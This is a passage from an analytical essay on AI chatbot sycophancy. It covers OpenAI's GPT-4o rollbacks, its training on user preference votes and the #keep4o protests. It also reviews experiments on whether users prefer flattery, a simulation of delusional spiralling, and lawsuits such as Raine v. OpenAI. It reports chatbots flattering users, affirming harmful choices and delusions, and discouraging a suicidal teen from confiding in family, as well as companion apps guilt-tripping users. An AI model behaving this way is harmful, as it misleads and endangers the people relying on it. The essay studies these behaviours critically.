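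OpenAI had a good reason for this. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team of Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. But the safeguard took people off GPT-4o in the very conversations many of them had chosen it for, and this led to further complaints.

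### Code Orange and code red

Managers at OpenAI worried that the safer model was not popular enough. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, writing that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who had access to OpenAI's Slack. His message linked to a memo of goals, including a 5% rise in daily active users by the end of the year.

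A team could reach that goal honestly, with faster answers or better pictures, or it could use flattery. More frequent daily use was one of the results that had favoured HH in April.

In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore act more like a friend again. In November the company released GPT-5.1 and described its Instant version as warmer than the previous one. Users could choose from eight personalities, including Friendly, Candid and Cynical, according to the Ukrainian article *OpenAI запустила GPT 5.1*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote that a single style no longer suited a product with more than 800 million users. This time OpenAI kept the previous models available for three months.

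On 1 December, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo asking for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delays to other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that the side projects were to stop for eight weeks.

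Google was the most immediate threat. Its Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on Chatbot Arena in November, according to *Ο Sam Altman σπεύδει να διορθώσει την κατεύθυνση της OpenAI* (2025), To Vima's Greek translation of the Journal's article. Anthropic had passed OpenAI among corporate customers. OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth up to $1.4 trillion and might be unable to pay for them if rivals kept taking its market share.

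The memo's first priority was to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* quotes Altman's example of what this should achieve: "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", meaning Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's chief executive was therefore naming a public ranking as a training goal and proposing to reach it with the kind of data that had contributed to the April failure.

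### Training on users' choices

The Journal's reporters also explained how GPT-4o had become so popular. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks them to pick the better one, and it was doing this millions of times a day. OpenAI used those choices as a training signal, and staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". It presumably works much like the training on human ratings described earlier, except that the choices come from ordinary users rather than hired raters.

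Each day, ChatGPT collected several times as many votes as Chatbot Arena had in roughly its first nine months. Arena's voters make the same kind of choice as ChatGPT's users, so a model trained on ChatGPT's comparisons should do well there. GPT-4o reached the top of Arena's ranking with a record score after its launch in May 2024. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that OpenAI paid close attention to that ranking. At staff meetings and on Slack, managers also promoted GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers.

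One person who worked on the model said the rise in daily use was striking, and large enough to notice without statistical analysis. But early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning, according to the English extracts from the article published by ziyunli. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates because GPT-4o was so popular with users.

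If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' choices long before the April 2025 update, and the thumbs ratings used in that update were one more signal of a similar kind.

The test results show that OpenAI could make GPT-4o much more popular without making it noticeably better at the hard subjects it was testing, so popularity was a poor guide to that kind of ability. The results don't show that LUPO taught the model flattery instead of ability. Many people use ChatGPT to draft emails or talk through a problem, and a science test would not measure an improvement in either.

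On the risk of repeating April's mistake, To Vima reported that Altman believed the company had mitigated the worst aspects of the approach and could now enjoy its advantages. That is an executive's judgment, and a claim this important needs published test results to support it. Tangermann took the opposite view, that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if it meant more sycophancy.

The next release doesn't help us choose between them. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 within about two weeks of the memo, after executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve it, so the new instruction can hardly have shaped its training much. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London later found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. A more relevant result comes from Transluce, a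 non-profit research laboratory, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released by OpenAI in 2026, was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. These findings support Altman on the most dangerous kind of validation, but they are weaker evidence about everyday agreement with a user's business plan or side of a quarrel.

### The second removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its style and warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which now offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

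The 0.1% figure probably understates demand. Only paying subscribers could choose a model at the time (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026), so if OpenAI counted all users, most of them had no way to choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty pays (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose. Also, 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people, although fewer than 800 million use ChatGPT on a given day. Even with these corrections, the great majority of subscribers had moved on from GPT-4o or never gone back to it.

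Two weeks was also short notice, given that Altman had promised "plenty". Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their Custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could also keep using GPT-4o, but on 17 February they lost the continually updated version that matched the one in ChatGPT. The latest version still available to them is from November 2024, before the spring 2025 updates that Altman had called sycophantic.

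The announcement set off the largest wave of protest yet. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting rose quickly after 29 January and peaked around the removal. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, nearly ten each on average, so the campaign was very persistent but small compared with ChatGPT's total audience.

Remarks by OpenAI's staff had made matters worse. At the launch of GPT-5 the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, and in November 2025 an employee who posts as "roon" wrote that the model was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it "dies soon". He later deleted the post. These remarks must have seemed cruel to people who regarded GPT-4o as a companion. The most common theme in Wu's collection was trust in OpenAI and how it had responded.

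The protests did not bring the model back. By then OpenAI had a warmer replacement and a usage figure to cite, both of which it had lacked in August.

### Flattery, warmth or choice

Users may have complained because they had got used to flattery and wanted it back. GPT-4o had a record of excessive validation, and the complaints came soon after a successor that validated less replaced it. Alternatively, users may have been asking for things any customer might reasonably want, such as a friendly manner, a tool that stays the same and some say in when it changes.

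For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers coded 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest, 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks; some did both. One user wrote that a companion called Rui would not be Rui without GPT-4o. Another had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its loss without notice a huge blow.

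Lai also tested whether the way OpenAI made the change mattered. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Language about grief and friendship did not rise in the same way. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because complaining about being denied a choice is already close to demanding rights, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. Still, it suggests that some of the anger was about how OpenAI had acted.

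Wu found a similar mixture over a longer period. Of the 22,879 posts that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count in two categories. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

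Neither study measured how many people missed the flattery, because neither had a category for it. Wu's style category includes empathy and understanding of context, but a user who writes that GPT-4o "understood" them may mean that it followed a complicated story or that it took their side. Hardly anyone explicitly asks to be flattered, since flattery works best on people who believe the praise. The near absence of such requests is therefore weak evidence that people did not want flattery.

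Other events favour the more innocent reading. Platformer reports that five days before GPT-5 arrived, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models and mourned the loss of their voice. Some ChatGPT users missed o3, OpenAI's reasoning model. People can evidently grow fond of a model that never became notorious for praising them. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments, describes a Japanese user who wrote of crying all morning over a lost friend and then asked to be able to choose the earlier model.

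Abruptness and a cold tone can't have been the whole problem, at least for the users who protested in February 2026. In August people could object to the lack of warning and the lack of a friendly alternative. By February OpenAI had given some warning and added settings for warmth, yet the campaign was larger. These users wanted GPT-4o in particular, either because they were attached to it or because it did something that the friendlier settings did not reproduce, possibly agreeing more readily.

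*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (March 2026) sets out to test the claim that newer models had become colder, and its title states its conclusion. The paper regards the campaign as grief over a broken attachment. It also relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, users' loyalty is poor evidence that the model was good for them. But the same could be true of loyal customers of almost any product, and it would be unfair to dismiss the workflow complaints on that basis.

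The protesters may also be unrepresentative. Turley's complaint that GPT-5 was not connecting with users concerned the wider audience, which matters more to OpenAI's income. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in several ways, including its automatic switching and the length of its answers, and Google was meanwhile improving its own chatbot. Any of these could explain a disappointing number of daily users. To find out how much flattery contributed, OpenAI would have to give comparable groups of users models that are equally warm but differ in how readily they agree, and compare how many users return.

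The public evidence suggests that users' attachment to GPT-4o and their loss of control explain the organised campaign better than an appetite for praise does, though flattery probably helped create some of the attachment. This distinction affects OpenAI's incentives less than it should, because daily user counts and users' choices between two answers reward both warmth and flattery. A company that responds to either measure can therefore end up supplying both.

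### Less flattery for free users

By late 2026 OpenAI was again saying publicly that it was reducing flattery. It said that GPT-5 had cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends. In August 2026 it promised that GPT-5.6 Sol would offer a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn’t be useful", Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model* reports. Some users complained in September that ChatGPT flattered as much as ever, but TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* describes five informal tests that left a different impression.

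On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free service and the cheap Go plan, to give shorter and less flattering answers. But in OpenAI's own tests the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the model offered in August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a harder set from 27.2 to 22.8. Its score on a mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7, a drop of about three times the standard error OpenAI gives for the new version.

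OpenAI changed length and tone together, and answers became about 12% shorter on average, so nobody outside the company can tell which change made the results worse. The results therefore don't show that flattery makes a model more accurate. OpenAI also didn't publish a comparison showing how much less the new version flatters. Users can check that the answers are shorter, but they have only their own impressions and the company's word that the new version flatters less.

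Plus and Pro subscribers kept their main model unchanged and get the updated one only after they use up their allowance of GPT-6 messages, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. In August 2025, too, paying customers could keep the tone they liked while free users got the less validating model. OpenAI may have had technical reasons in 2026, and shorter answers are cheaper to produce for people who pay little or nothing. But an unpopular change of tone is also riskier to impose on subscribers, because OpenAI loses revenue if they cancel.

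OpenAI also rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 and dropped most of the detailed instructions on style. The tone should now adapt to each person's preferences, though the document still lists honesty among its main values. Someone who dislikes compliments should get fewer, but the risk of sycophancy is greater for someone who enjoys them, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that merely placing a user's profile before a question made models agree more often when they shouldn't.

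## Experiments on what users prefer and trust

OpenAI's figures on return visits and the campaign to keep GPT-4o leave it unclear how much people wanted the flattery itself. Controlled experiments can test this more directly, but two groups of researchers drew nearly opposite conclusions about the market from theirs. Cheng and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in *Science* in March 2026, found that people preferred and trusted flattering answers, and doubted that market forces alone would correct the problem. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people slightly disliked a chatbot that flattered more than usual. Both groups can be right because they offered people different alternatives to flattery and asked about different parts of life.

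### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often chatbots approve of what a user has done or plans to do. They tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of prompts. The first set contained 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame for a dispute. In every case, the forum had blamed the poster. The third contained 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

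The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the 49 is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, which is a much bigger gap than the wording suggests. On the advice requests, people approved 39% of the time, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate. The average difference is 48, which puts the average model at about 87%, more than twice the human rate. A 49% relative increase would put it at only about 58%. On the Reddit disputes, the human rate is 0%, so the 51 reported there can only be a difference in percentage points, because a percentage increase on zero can't be calculated.

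Other features of the test make the result look stronger than it is. The researchers counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. They report that the gap persisted when they counted the remaining answers in other ways. The human rate on the Reddit disputes is 0% because the researchers kept only posts whose writers the forum had blamed. They also told the models to reply to these posts only with "at fault" or "not at fault". Random answers would clear the writer half the time, so the models' average of 51% could come from either poor moral judgment or sycophancy. The advice requests are better evidence that chatbots favour the user.

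### Flattery against condemnation

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how people react to this. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum in which users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each person read one reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

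The flattering replies did better on every commercial measure. Participants rated their quality 9 to 15% higher. In the live chats, participants trusted the flattering chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher (0.61 points on a seven-point scale). They were also 1.04 points more certain that they had been in the right, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

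One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied the tone, giving some people a warm, chatty reply and others a plain one. Tone made no significant difference to ratings of quality or to people's intention to return. These participants were responding to having someone on their side rather than to a friendly manner. This may help explain why some users still wanted GPT-4o after OpenAI added settings for warmth.

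The weakness of the experiments is that they compared a flattering chatbot with an unrealistically harsh one. For the live chats in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. No company sells a chatbot like the second, whereas the first endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The experiment therefore estimates what a company would lose if its chatbot started condemning its customers, but it would be more useful to know what the company would lose by making the chatbot fair. The flattering chatbot led by about half a point in perceived quality, which is rather small considering how unpleasant the alternative must have been.

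Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test neutral replies, which were hard to design because people often took them as quiet approval. If this is generally true, a developer could drop explicit praise for bad decisions without making users feel judged, though some would still be misled into thinking the chatbot approved.

### A choice between three assistants

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, later made the missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). They had 500 people describe a personal situation and then talk briefly to three assistants, labelled only A, B and C. All three ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format. One supported the user's views, one set out several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning.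 Each person then picked the assistant they would most like to keep talking to.

Users chose the flattering assistant 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations affected the result much. People who chose the flattering assistant were especially likely to say it understood them best, and they called it the easiest to talk to more often than people who chose the challenging assistant did. They were no more likely than anyone else to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it was the most objective.

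So a majority chose flattery without claiming that it helped them more. In a separate experiment by the same group, with 391 people, participants felt that the flattering assistant gave them considerably more emotional support and recognition than the neutral one, but they rated the two about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A company could improve its advice and still lose some of these users to a rival that made them feel understood.

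Even when discussing their own troubles, though, 45.4% of people did not choose the flattering assistant after talking to it. The neutral one was also blander than an ordinary chatbot. Because GPT-4o tends to validate users unprompted, the researchers ran the neutral assistant's answers through a second step to remove any remaining validation. People were therefore choosing between deliberate support and none. The experiment shows that many would miss validation if a developer removed it, but it doesn't show that they want more than current products give them.

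Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether a flattering assistant makes people think worse of the other person in a dispute. Among 1,099 participants, they found that one conversation with it didn't increase blame or reduce perspective-taking compared with a neutral assistant. The *Science* paper compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so part of the harm it reported may reflect the critical chatbot pushing people towards apologising, rather than the flattering one pushing them away from it. The two teams asked different questions, so the later result doesn't overturn the earlier one, but comparing flattery with condemnation probably exaggerates the effect of flattery alone.

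### An extra dose of flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann, two economists, took a chatbot that behaved much like those people already use and made it flatter more. They recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study. For example, participants estimated a tax bill or decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Many of the decisions affected what they earned.

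For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. The standard chatbot had instructions meant to imitate ChatGPT. The more flattering version was also instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Both versions mostly raised considerations that supported the user's leaning. The share was 62% for the standard chatbot, and the extra instruction increased it to 77%.

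After each chat, people rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted the same one again in a later task. The more flattering version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. People asked for it again 1.5 percentage points less often, against an average of about 65%, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. All three effects are so small that a company would barely notice them in its sales, but they are good evidence against a strong appetite for extra flattery, at least in decisions of this kind.

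Users cared much more about which model they were talking to. Half the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on GPT-5.2, and people rated the newer model 0.18 points more useful and chose it again 5.6 points more often. A company could therefore release a better model that was also considerably more flattering, and users could still prefer it to the old one. Reputation would then do little to correct the flattery, because customers judge the whole product.

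The extra flattery made the advice worse. In tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to the standard chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who had no chat. The more flattering version helped less, though the difference was not significant in every version of the analysis. It also made people surer of their decisions. Participants rated it only 0.07 points less useful, which suggests that they noticed little of the loss.

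The standard chatbot also moved people away from their first inclination. The gap between those who leaned one way and those who leaned the other shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, even though the chatbot mostly gave each side arguments that supported it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, and 82.3% predicted that the gap would widen. The gap probably shrank because people had already thought of the arguments for their own side, while the few opposing ones were new to them. This benefit almost disappeared with the more flattering chatbot. Users therefore have a sensible reason to trust an ordinary chatbot despite its flattery, but a company that flatters too much will weaken that reason before users notice any change.

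Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have found the amount of validation users like best. If so, users would mildly punish a company for adding more, and might also punish it for offering less. The experiment did not include a less flattering version, so it cannot show how large the penalty for less validation would be. The complaints about GPT-5 in August 2025 suggest that it could be larger than the penalty for more.

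The same researchers tested whether the market as a whole was drifting towards flattery by sending 60 standard opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This tendency had increased slightly since 2024, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.136). Even if the increase is real, models would take about ten years at that pace to reach the level of the experiment's more flattering chatbot.

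That result is reassuring, but the test covered only first replies to questions about economic choices. A model could discuss savings rates even-handedly and still side with the user against a sister or an employer. Most of the answers also came through developers' interfaces, which leave out the saved memories that can make a chatbot more agreeable. A steady average over two years could easily hide a release that flattered users excessively for a few days, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

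### Reconciling the results

The results of three studies are consistent with a preference that rises as a chatbot becomes more supportive, levels off near where current products are, and then dips a little. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred a chatbot close to the commercial level of flattery to one that condemned the user. Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people preferred deliberately supportive assistants to neutral and challenging ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people were slightly less pleased with a chatbot that flattered more than any current product than with one at the commercial level.

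This incentive would discourage a developer from returning to gushing praise, but equally from cutting ordinary validation down to what the user's situation warrants. OpenAI's A/B test of HH doesn't fit the pattern neatly, but HH differed from its predecessor in other ways besides flattery.

The subject of the conversation also matters, perhaps more than the amount of flattery. Someone estimating a tax bill for a bonus wants the correct figure and loses money if the chatbot agrees with a wrong one. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may want advice but would also like to hear that the friend was at fault, and no payment depends on whether that is true. Participants in the economic experiment asked for a chatbot's help more often in tasks with a correct answer than in moral ones. The moral tasks were mild, such as sharing money with a stranger, and nobody had accused the participant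 of anything. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could have stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is at stake.

Settling this would require an experiment that offers the same people several levels of validation, including the level typical of commercial chatbots, on both kinds of question. Until then, we can't reliably use the economic experiment to predict what users want when they ask about a marriage, or the experiments on personal conflict to predict what they want from a spreadsheet assistant.

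### Liking an answer and trusting it later

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns immediate preference, which is what a user likes at the end of a conversation. A developer with a reputation to protect should care more about lasting trust, which is whether users keep relying on a chatbot after finding out how its advice worked in practice.

This is true even of the results labelled as trust. The questionnaire used by Cheng and colleagues includes items on whether the AI is dependable, consistent and truthful. Participants answered it after a single reply or one short conversation, so they could not know whether the chatbot was consistent and had not yet acted on anything it told them. Their answers measure first impressions, which do sell products but which users might later revise.

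Ibrahim and colleagues ran the longest of these studies. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could have done harm.

Participants with the flattering assistant showed no sign of tiring of it over three weeks. They found their conversations more helpful than the other groups did, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow the advice. They also felt increasingly understood, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral assistant, although neither assistant remembered earlier conversations. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family. This gap was 0.37 points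 smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

Their satisfaction with real social contact was lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. But such an effect might never damage a chatbot's reputation, because someone who finds their friends a little less understanding than before will probably blame the friends. In a further experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a flattering assistant expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. A company can gain in this way while the user's friends lose out, because they can't compete for the user's attention on the same terms.

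The study is weaker evidence of whether people would have stayed as paying customers. Participants received an extra $10 for finishing all 12 conversations, so the 84% completion rate doesn't measure loyalty. The study also lasted only three weeks, while some people had used GPT-4o for many months. A user who takes bad advice about a job or a relationship may take a year to find out it was bad, and even then may not connect the result with the chatbot.

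Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, show more plainly that engagement can rise while goodwill falls. De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when such an app responds to a user's goodbye by trying to make them feel guilty or curious about what it was going to say next. These messages kept people talking for longer, but made them angry and more inclined to leave the app. A manager who looked only at conversation length would consider the tactic a success until users started cancelling.

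Flattery is less likely to provoke that kind of backlash. A user who gets a guilt trip when trying to leave knows that the app is working against them, whereas one who is told they handled an argument well feels helped and has no reason to be angry unless they later learn that the praise was undeserved.

### Whether users notice

Some users notice flattery and run their own tests to confirm it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, dating from July to December 2025. Users most easily spotted routine praise at the start of an answer, which many found irritating and a waste of time. Some users submitted business ideas they knew were bad, and one of them reported that ChatGPT supported every idea. Others pretended to be a different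 person, asked the same question in two ways to see whether the answer changed, or gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini.

These methods are of little use to someone who sincerely wants to know whether to leave their husband. Comparing versions from memory is also unreliable. One user recalled that GPT-4o had been objective in April and became too agreeable after May. If they meant April 2025, that was the month in which OpenAI withdrew an update for being too flattering.

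We cannot tell from the Reddit study what share of users notice sycophancy, because the researchers searched for words connected with it and so mostly found people who had something to say about it. Not everyone who noticed it objected. Some users who were isolated, or dealing with trauma or mental illness, said they deliberately sought affirmation and found it comforting. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing it altogether might be a mistake. These users may well be getting something they need, but they also have the most to lose if the chatbot affirms a dangerous belief, and a company would not learn of the problem from their continued loyalty.

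Participants in the experiments weren't looking for flattery and mostly didn't notice it. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the critical one. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply changed their view of the dispute just as much.

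Flattery becomes less persuasive when it is overdone. In the experiment that varied tone, a warm style reduced how much a flattering reply increased trust in the AI's integrity. Noshin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people found agreement insincere or manipulative when it was combined with a very friendly manner. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, a study by Sun and Wang found that agreement without flattery increased trust. A cynical developer would respond to these results by making the chatbot stop complimenting users but still agree with them.

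### What happens when users are warned

One possible remedy is to warn users that chatbots flatter, so that they can discount the answers. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this on simulated users who reason perfectly. If a warning doesn't fully protect these users, it probably won't fully protect real people either.

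Each simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts by giving it a 50% chance. The claim is true, and each piece of evidence supports it with probability 3/5. If the claim were false, that probability would be 2/5. In every round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and the user revises the probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. In some share of its replies, the chatbot flatters the user by choosing the report that best supports the opinion just stated. In the rest, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.

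A user who suspects nothing multiplies the odds of the claim by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5) after each supporting report and divides them by 1.5 after each opposing one. A single opposing report lowers the probability of the claim from 50% to 40%, and 12 more opposing reports than supporting ones lower it to below 1%. The researchers call this a catastrophic delusional spiral, since the user is more than 99% sure of something false. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of flattery. Almost none of the users spiralled with a chatbot that never flattered, but half did with one that always flattered and invented evidence when necessary.

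The feedback comes from the user's own opinions. A user who happens to see opposing evidence becomes a little more doubtful and so more likely to voice doubt, and the chatbot then supplies more evidence for doubting. The chatbot does this without aiming to persuade anyone of any particular view.

Stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a chatbot that reports only accurate evidence can still give the user a distorted sample. An impartial chatbot reports opposing evidence to a doubtful user 40% of the time. A flattering chatbot that must tell the truth does so whenever at least one of its two items is opposing, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6).

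The researchers then told users exactly how the chatbot might flatter them, but left them to work out how often it did. The share who became certain of the falsehood fell sharply, to one or two percent at most. But when the chatbot could invent evidence, the risk of becoming certain of the falsehood was still higher than with an impartial chatbot at flattery rates between 10% and 50%. The risk began to fall at 60%, because agreement that frequent made the flattery easier to detect. When the chatbot could report only true evidence, the risk for warned users continued to rise with the rate of flattery, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

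The simulated users had no friends or search engine to consult and could not switch to another chatbot, so the exact rates are a poor guide to real life. The pattern is more informative, and the little evidence from real people is consistent with it. In the economic experiment, the chatbot influenced participants who named flattery or sycophancy as a major concern about AI much as it influenced everyone else. Chandra and colleagues also point to Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy, but this did not end his delusion.

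### Where trust has a hold

Developers can lose users' trust if their chatbots flatter excessively enough for users to recognise it. People on Reddit found gushing answers irritating, and people rated an exaggeratedly flattering version lower even in four-minute chats about money. This risk also exists to some extent where users can check an answer or ask a rival's chatbot the same thing, as programmers and accountants often can. A developer who sells mainly to such customers has a commercial reason to limit flattery, although they might tolerate a good deal of it from a model that is better overall.

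Commercial and reputational incentives do much less to restrain a chatbot that quietly takes the user's side in a personal matter. Users like this and tend to mistake it for objectivity, and any damage appears later, usually in another part of their lives. Competition might even make the problem worse, because the people who chose the flattering assistant in the three-way test would presumably choose a flattering rival too.

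If a company asked users weeks later how its chatbot's advice had turned out, it would still miss users who never realised the advice was bad. Any pressure on the developer then has to come from people who can compare many conversations or who see the harm afterwards, including researchers, relatives and courts.

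## Lawsuits and official inquiries

In November 2025 Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By then families and former users had begun to sue OpenAI, so harms that had never led to complaints or cancelled subscriptions could now cost the company money.

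The newspaper's count gives a minimum number of such crises. It does not give a rate, because the reporters did not sample users at random. It also does not show that ChatGPT caused the crises, because in an audience as large as ChatGPT's, some people will become psychotic or suicidal whatever their chatbot tells them.

After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Like the newspaper's much smaller number, this estimate includes people who were ill before they used the app. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have worsened these outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more.

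Individual cases can offer better evidence than any of these totals because the conversations survive. A court can read what the person wrote, what ChatGPT answered and how both changed over several months. OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

### Raine v. OpenAI

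Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and helped him plan his death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended.

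Adam's parents wrote in their complaint, which Courthouse News quotes, that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever Adam expressed. They also allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to maximise engagement, with a memory and a human-like manner, and rushed its safety testing, according to a law firm's summary, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death and Product Liability Claims Over Teen’s ChatGPT Use*. They further allege that OpenAI's moderation systems flagged Adam's messages for self-harm but did not intervene, although the company already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

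Adam died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, the update it withdrew in April 2025, so HH played no part in his death. During his last two weeks, the default model was GG, the version OpenAI later restored. If the Raines are right, the dangerous validation came from versions of GPT-4o that had caused much less public embarrassment.

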